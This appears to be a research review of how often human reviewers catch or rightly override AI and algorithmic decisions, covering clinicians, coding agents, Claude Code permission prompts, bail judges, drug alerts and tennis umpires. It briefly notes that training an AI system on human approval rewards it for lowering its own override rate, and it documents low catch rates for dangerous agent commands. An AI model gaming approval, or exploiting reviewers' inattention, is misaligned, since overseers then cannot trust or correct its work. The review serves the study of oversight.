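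Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, their scores on those cases fell by about twice as much. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The 20 hours of training did not prevent the drop, though the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

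Physicians can also get too little out of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access must have rejected many of the model's good answers or failed to obtain them.

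### Withholding doubtful advice

One possible way to keep wrong advice from misleading people is to hide the advice most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI predicted how likely each condition was.

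The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could identify the AI's wrong predictions. They showed these predictions to one group of clinicians. For the other group, they replaced them with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. They also hid a few correct predictions from this second group, since no real filter would be perfect. The results below cover only decisions where the prediction was selected for hiding, whether or not the clinician saw it.

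| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Many clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it meant no such thing. This resembles an error of omission. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had.

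Clinicians got 38% of these decisions wrong without any AI (first column), and wrong advice raised that to 50%. So most of the wrong decisions made after wrong advice would probably have happened anyway, because the cases were hard. A reviewer can miss an AI's error because of automation bias or because they don't know the answer, and a low catch rate alone does not show which. Warning reviewers about automation bias would do little to help those who don't know the answer.

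### Cadets and civilians

Training might still reduce automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

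In the easier rounds with AI advice, participants could check the answer against a guide. In those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

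The second pair of figures is probably far too high as a measure of aversion, because it seems to include every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right all along and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The percentages cover 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 expected if 236 cadets each played five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each.

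The first pair of figures is too low because the same denominator includes rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. They estimated that the chance of following the wrong advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets' advantage is about as large on this measure.

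Military training may not explain the advantage, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Cadets also paid more attention to how far the developers had tested the source of the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. Override rates can therefore depend on what reviewers are told about a system, whether or not it is true.

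### Hidden faults in finished work

A radiologist reviews one suggestion at a time, but someone who supervises an AI agent may receive finished work that took many steps, any of which may contain an error.

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people who knew some Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

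Catch rates for different defects varied widely around that average. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task but only 8% in a task called "Conflicts", so the researchers could have reported a rate close to either figure for the same people by choosing different tasks. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

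The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, presumably reading or thinking.

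Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed the checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, the catch rate depends partly on how recently the reviewer saw an error, and people reviewing a reliable system rarely see one.

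Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent that shows a running record of its steps. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's record that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the cart held only two.

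The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to treat reviewers' satisfaction with a tool as evidence that they are catching errors.

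### A 97% approval rate

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, so their users make many small approval decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The contrast shows that Claude Code's users are quite willing to disagree with it, but not that plans are 13 times as likely to be wrong as commands. Users see a plan when they are thinking about the task, and they may reject it just to ask for a different approach. Permission prompts appear in the middle of the work, and most are probably for routine commands that deserve approval.

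To test whether people would notice a command they should not approve, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

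The 3% override rate and the 13.6% catch rate are not enough to work out how often Claude Code's commands are wrong. The formula for the override rate also includes how often users reject commands that were fine, which the experiment did not measure.

| If this share of commands is wrong | users must reject this share of right commands | and approve this many wrong ones per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
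| 0% | 3.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 43 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 86 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 173 |
| about 22% | 0% | 191 |

Every row gives the same 97% approval rate. At one extreme, Claude Code never proposes a wrong command, and all the rejections are mistakes or changes of mind. At the other, 22% of its commands are wrong and every rejection is justified. If users caught only 5% of wrong commands, as the testers did late in their sessions, the upper limit on the share of wrong commands would rise to 60%.

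Even that range assumes that the 13.6% catch rate applies to the users who produced the 97%, and it may not. Those users were working on their own projects, with their own files at risk, while the 13.6% comes from paid testers in an environment built for the study. Real users might be more careful because they have something to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, and that might have made them more careful than real users.

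The two figures also cover different kinds of error. The testers faced a clearly dangerous command, while a real user may reject a harmless one because it is not what they asked for. Users might catch most harmless but unwanted commands and miss dangerous ones, or the reverse.

The decline during sessions fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after approving dozens of them. But Anthropic's article does not mention whether the position of the dangerous command was assigned at random. If it was not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

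Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to support replacing most permission prompts in its product with an automated check by default, and a low human catch rate strengthened the case for that change. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests wear people down, but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims. The basic finding is believable, since 910 of 1,053 people approved a plainly dangerous command and other experiments also find low catch rates. The exact catch rate of 13.6% is less likely to hold for other users and commands.

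### When users supervise in a different way

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, and many experienced users turn them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

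If this explanation is right, someone who switches from reviewing prompts to interrupting the agent will affect the interruption rate instead of the rejection rate. A company that tracked only rejected prompts would miss this person's supervision after the switch, while one that tracked only interruptions would either think the supervision was new or conclude that the agent had got worse.

The rejection rate can also change because some people stop seeing prompts. For example, if half of all prompts go to careful users, who reject 5%, and half to hurried users, who reject 1%, the overall rejection rate is 3%. If the hurried users all switch to automatic approval, the rate rises to 5%, although the agent proposes the same commands and nobody has become more careful. If the careful users switch instead, it falls to 1%.

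The number of interruptions doesn't measure the number of errors either. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. In another 5%, the user had changed the requirements, which doesn't reflect the quality of the agent's earlier work.

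Humans were also less involved in complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, an override rate pooled across all reviewed actions will give too much weight to the simple ones.

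At Anthropic, fewer human interventions did accompany better work. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions in a staff Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, the fall in interventions could equally have meant that staff had stopped checking.

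## When people override an AI, are they usually right?

How often people are right to override an AI varies widely with who they are and what they know. In a large study of US bail judges, most would have made better decisions by following the algorithm they overruled. In a study of outpatient prescribing, experts approved 92% of doctors' overrides of allergy warnings but only 12% of their overrides of warnings about kidney function.

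When a decision is a plain yes or no, the reviewer and the system can't both be right about it. An override is therefore more likely than not to mark an error only if reviewers are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the system. With e for the error rate, d for the catch rate and f for the false-override rate, as before, the share of overrides that are right is:

e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

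For the invented System A, with its 5% error rate, that comes to 39%. If its reviewers still caught 60% of wrong decisions and overturned 5% of right ones when checking other systems, the share would change a great deal:

| System's error rate | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 75% |

As a system improves, a larger share of overrides are mistakes, even if reviewers are just as careful. An override can still be a useful warning when most overrides are wrong. In System A, 5% of all decisions are wrong, compared with 39% of those that reviewers override. That is enough to justify checking an overridden decision again, but not to conclude that it was wrong.

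### Bail and the missing outcomes

Calculating the share of overrides that are right requires knowing whether the person or the AI was right, and often nobody can know. For example, a US bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

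When a judge releases a defendant despite an algorithm's recommendation of jail, the court later finds out whether the defendant returns. But if the judge jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether that person would have come back. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, explains that the judge may have jailed someone because of something the score leaves out, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. The two groups would then differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

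Random assignment of cases to judges offers a better solution. Suppose a court assigns cases by rota, so every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. A strict judge releases 70% of her defendants, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 95% of his, and 14% of those released do. Extending a straight line through these two points to a release rate of 100% suggests that 148 of every 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. For every 1,000 defendants, the strict judge releases 700, of whom 70 commit misconduct, so about 78 of the 300 she jails (26%) would have done so if released.

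The method needs some judges who release nearly everyone, because the further the line extends beyond the most lenient judge, the more the estimate depends on the line being straight.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention, just over half of the overrides left a defendant in jail, with no outcome to check.

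A judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants but override its decision because she is stricter or more lenient than whoever set the cut-off. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead.

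By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the later *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper.

The 90% figure is a share of judges, not of overrides. From the published averages, roughly 29% of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, so about seven in ten of those overrides turned out well if judged by outcome alone. But the algorithm had rated these defendants only as riskier than others, not as likely to commit misconduct, and the judges were jailing people with lower scores. An override can therefore end well and still be a worse choice than the one the algorithm would have made with the same jail space.

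The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to jail at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It depends on a small gap between the misconduct rate of released defendants, 15.9%, and the extrapolated rate for all defendants, 14.7%, and the extrapolated rate could easily be off by a point. The 90% estimate is more certain, with a standard error of 6 points. It stays at 87% or more when the researchers extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allow for any outcome beyond that.

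The conclusions depended heavily on random assignment. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

Perhaps the judges were pursuing other goals, such as sparing parents or workers from jail. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might not follow it. The researchers tried different definitions of misconduct and split the defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers did not split defendants by employment or family, so these results don't fully rule out that explanation.

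### A trial that favoured the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a result less favourable to the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used age and criminal history to score defendants and recommended either cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to go free, or release without a deposit. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

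| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Only the right-hand column contains overrides, because a judge can't override advice she hasn't seen. But in the left-hand column, where the judge decided without seeing the PSA's advice, she still disagreed with it in about 30% of cases. Seeing the advice reduced that disagreement by less than a fifth, so most of the overrides in this court came from opinions the judge would have held without the tool.

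Randomising the advice also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Because defendants are assigned at random, the two groups should contain the same number of people who would behave well if released without a deposit. Suppose the judge releases 600 such people without a deposit in the group with advice and 580 in the group without advice. She must then have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 20 fewer people in the group with advice. This calculation doesn't require the total number of people who would behave well.

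Showing the judge the PSA's advice made no detectable difference to how often she was wrong. Following the PSA in every case would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The PSA never decided cases alone in the study, so the researchers could only put bounds on this comparison, but the bounds were narrow enough to show that the PSA would have done worse.

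The judge was therefore better than the tool overall, but that doesn't establish that she overrode it in the right cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release, and concluded that the judge "does not necessarily override the PSA recommendations correctly".

The Wisconsin result and the 90% finding can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin researchers tested the recommendations as issued, including the cut-off. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while about 5% of all cases ended in a new violent crime. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still give worse advice because its cut-off is too harsh. If the cut-off is too harsh,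 a lenient override is often right, and the remedy is to move the cut-off. The studies also cover different tools and courts, which could explain some of the difference in results.

### What other research on judges adds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk tools and that there is little evidence on when this helps. They cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of what the judges added case by case was noise. Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The 20% is a minimum and comes from a different set of judges than the 90% figure, so the two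 are compatible, but it also shows how much the assumptions matter.

Sentencing overrides are harder to classify as right or wrong because judges may properly consider more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac found that when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies, judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth calls for a shorter sentence, in which case her override isn't evidence of whether the score was accurate.

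### Hiring managers who make exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who could hire against the advice of a job test. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, who left the job sooner. Angelova and colleagues cite this as a sign that discretion may have made hiring decisions less accurate.

Selective labels also limit this evidence, since nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. The comparison is between managers rather than individual exceptions, so a manager with a poor record may still have made some excellent exceptions. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire. A manager who prefers ambitious applicants may hire people who do well but soon leave for a better job.

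In the bail study, how often a judge overrode the algorithm had no statistically significant relationship with how well she did, so the study doesn't support using override rates to identify weak reviewers. Override rates can also change without much effect on results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

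### Child-welfare workers and a software fault

The best evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a technical fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The software labelled the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, although a worker could still decline one with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, making some scores too high and others too low.

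De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. Overridden labels were only moderately more likely to be wrong than labels the workers followed, and workers followed most of the wrong labels.

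Call workers did better when the fault made a score too low. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and decided to provide services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This supports the call workers' judgement independently of the model, though only for families they chose to investigate.

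"Wrong" in most of this study means different from the score the model should have produced. That score could still be a poor guide to a child's safety. A worker could also have good reason to decline a correctly labelled call, such as when a colleague had recently investigated the family. Some of the overrides counted as mistakes were therefore probably sensible.

The workers may never have noticed that anything was wrong with the software. But they had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and they could still open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the model received a zero. A worker who formed her own view from those records would disagree with a faulty score more often than with a sound one. An override can therefore be informative even if the reviewer hasn't spotted the machine's mistake, as long as her opinion is reasonably accurate and doesn't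 depend on the machine's output.

The fault was also unusually easy for people to work around, because it corrupted the model's inputs but not the workers' copy. If the records had been wrong, the workers and the model would have shared the mistake, and workers might not have overridden the model more often than usual.

### Drug alerts: similar rates, opposite verdicts

Hospitals have the largest body of data on whether overrides are justified. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug. Most of these alerts use fixed rules, not machine learning. An alert may appear whenever two drugs on a list are prescribed together, whatever the doctor knows about the patient.

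Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. Pharmacists, doctors and nurses who checked the patients' charts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows that the override rate reveals little about how many overrides are appropriate. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the chart reviewers judged inappropriate.

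| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose for patients with poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Clash between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often. A hospital that looked only at override rates might switch off both kinds as mostly unnecessary, which would be reasonable for many allergy alerts but dangerous for the kidney alerts.

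The expert verdicts also depend on the standard the reviewers apply. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers alerts about drug clashes in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors there overrode 60% of the alerts, almost exactly the rate for drug clashes in the table. Both studies cover 2009 to 2011. Yet reviewers considered 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so a choice of cautious prescribers doesn't explain the higher figure. Different alerts or different criteria must account for the gap. Pairs of experts within each study agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same criteria in the same way.

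Some overrides aren't disagreements. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts included plans to monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". The software records these as overrides because the prescription went ahead, even though the doctor took the advice. It would be a mistake to count them as errors by the software or carelessness by the doctor.

Accepting an alert isn't good evidence that it was right, either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode. Only 28 were clinically relevant, but doctors accepted 182, so at least 154 of the accepted alerts were irrelevant. The researchers chose these drugs because they expected their alerts to be poor, so the proportion of accepted alerts that are irrelevant would be lower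 for alerts in general.

### What good overriders do differently

The most obvious reason to expect an override to be right is that the reviewer has private information, meaning facts the system lacks. The bail study suggests that having it is not enough. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information.

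The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict it. In a survey, weaker judges gave more weight than stronger judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The division between the groups is rough because the stronger group includes any judge with more than about a 10% estimated chance of beating the algorithm, so some of its members probably didn't beat it.

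Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer who has time to question people might have better private information than these judges had.

Feedback on outcomes should help people learn which facts matter, but bail judges get distorted feedback because they may hear about released defendants who commit crimes and never about jailed defendants who would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges reacted to hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually someone another judge had released. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates, while the stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

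Immediate feedback seems to improve human predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted reoffending. Participants did relatively well when they learned straight after each prediction whether it was correct, and considerably worse in studies where they weren't told. Courts can't provide such feedback, because the outcome may take months to appear and never appears for people in jail.

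Expertise has mixed effects. A bail judge's years of experience made no significant difference, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Abaluck and colleagues on doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. Most departures had no measurable justification, and many doctors did no better than chance. By contrast, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline doesn't apply.

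Whether a reviewer is right to override an AI probably depends more on the kind of task than on the reviewer's general seniority. A pharmacist can look up a patient's kidney function, and a call worker can check whether a family has a history with the county, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will return to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that forecasts of behaviour involve uncertainty that no person or model can remove, so an experienced reviewer has less information for spotting a wrong forecast than for spotting a wrong fact.

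Professional judgement can also reduce unfairness or add to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of each. In Allegheny County, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

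The same paper reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two models of similar accuracy gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission. When reviewers pay this little attention to a score, they at least reach their disagreements with it independently. But admission has no agreed right answer, so no one could say which disagreements were justified.

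### Simple algorithms and current models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple systems. The bail tools add up points, the drug alerts follow rules, and the admissions models scored applicants in the 2021–22 cycle, although the paper appeared in 2026. Angelova and colleagues found that a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have beaten 95% of the judges they studied instead of 90%, which suggests that overrides become harder to justify as models improve.

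Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model far weaker than today's best, the same facts that the PSA used in the Wisconsin cases and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. No judge saw its answers, so the test doesn't measure whether people are right when they override language models.

Current models can read a whole case file, so reviewers have less of the private information that made their overrides worthwhile. But these models also give reasons, which reviewers can check against the file, as they couldn't with a bare score. If a model is wrong in only 1% of yes-or-no decisions, most overrides will be correct only if reviewers are more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

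## How do people, institutions and AI systems adapt when the rate matters?

Override and reversal rates change when people have something to gain or lose from them. A judge may dislike reversals, a manager may set reviewers a target, and an insurer may find it cheaper to concede an appeal than to defend a denial. Developers can train an AI system on people's approval, which rewards the system for lowering its own override rate. All of these can change the rate without changing how accurate the decisions are. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

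### Judges who expect an appeal

*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that judges who dislike reversals can leave more mistakes uncorrected, even if every judge wants the right side to win.

In the model, a plaintiff sues a defendant, and nobody knows for certain who deserves to win. The trial judge can put effort into learning more about the case before she rules. The loser appeals and decides how hard to look for proof that she was wrong. If he finds it, the appeals court reverses her ruling. Otherwise, it usually upholds the ruling.

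In Hübert's model, one side has more resources than the other, as when an individual sues a large company. The loser's chance of exposing a wrong ruling equals the probability that the ruling was wrong divided by the loser's cost of searching. In Hübert's illustrations, that cost is 1.1 for the stronger side and 2 for the weaker one. If a ruling has a 50% chance of being wrong, the company would expose a mistake about 45% of the time when it loses, and the individual would do so 25% of the time.

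If a judge decides 1,000 evenly balanced cases after learning all she can about each, half of her rulings will be wrong whichever side she favours.

| | She rules for the individual | She rules for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong rulings that the loser exposes | 227 | 125 |
| Reversal rate | 22.7% | 12.5% |
| Wrong rulings that stand | 273 | 375 |

A judge who cares mainly about the final result rules for the individual, because the company will often find the mistake if she is wrong. If she cares mainly about avoiding reversals, she rules for the company. This cuts her reversal rate by almost half but leaves about 100 more people or companies with the wrong result.

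In Hübert's model, δ is the value a judge places on a right result and k is what she loses from a reversal. She leans towards the stronger side if k is greater than δ, leans towards the weaker side if k is less, and is impartial only when the two are equal. This lean can make her rule against the side she thinks is more likely to be right. For example, when k is six times δ and search costs are the same, she rules for the company, the stronger side, until the individual's chance of deserving to win reaches about 56%.

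Disliking reversals also has a benefit. If work on a case yields fairly accurate information, a judge with k above δ works harder than she would if nobody could appeal. A judge with k below δ works less, because she relies on the loser to find her mistakes. The net effect on errors depends on how these changes in effort compare with the lean.

Hübert has no data on whether judges lean this way, but he cites studies suggesting that trial judges try to avoid reversals. Unequal litigants are also common. About 25% of the federal civil cases filed in 2016 had a plaintiff without a lawyer, while about 3% had a defendant without one. The same reasoning would apply to a claims reviewer whose employer judges her by reversals. She could improve her record by approving requests from the hospitals that appeal most effectively and refusing requests from patients who won't appeal.

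Random assignment makes reviewers easier to compare, but it may also increase errors. In Hübert's model, judges who care more about a type of case are also better at handling it, and giving them some freedom to choose cases can produce fewer errors than assigning cases at random.

### Tennis umpires under electronic review

Tennis offers evidence of how officials respond to the prospect of public correction. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a line call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the crowd on the stadium screen where the ball had landed, and the call was changed if it was wrong.

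*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' mistakes in 109 men's singles matches played before players could challenge calls with those in 589 played afterward. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, which made it possible to measure mistakes in both periods, including those nobody challenged.

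Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, the share of out balls wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while the share of in balls wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, that usually settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues can't separate the wish to avoid these disputes from embarrassment or other motives, because the public reversals and the awkward rulings began at the same time.

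Officials don't seem to have been trying simply to minimise reversals. For balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. At those rates, if officials made 40 wrong "in" calls and 60 wrong "out" calls, challenges would overturn about 27 of the 100. If officials shifted to 60 wrong "in" calls and 40 wrong "out" calls, challenges would overturn about 29, so reversals would rise with no change in the number of mistakes.

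Total errors may have fallen slightly after challenges were introduced. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye would fix their mistakes.

The tournaments that introduced challenges differed from those that had not yet done so, which weakens the comparison. Among events observed both with and without challenges, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. But officials responded similarly within matches. After Hawk-Eye reversed a wrong "out" call, they called more close balls in for the rest of the match, and after it reversed a wrong "in" call, they called fewer in. They reacted more strongly to reversals of "out" calls.

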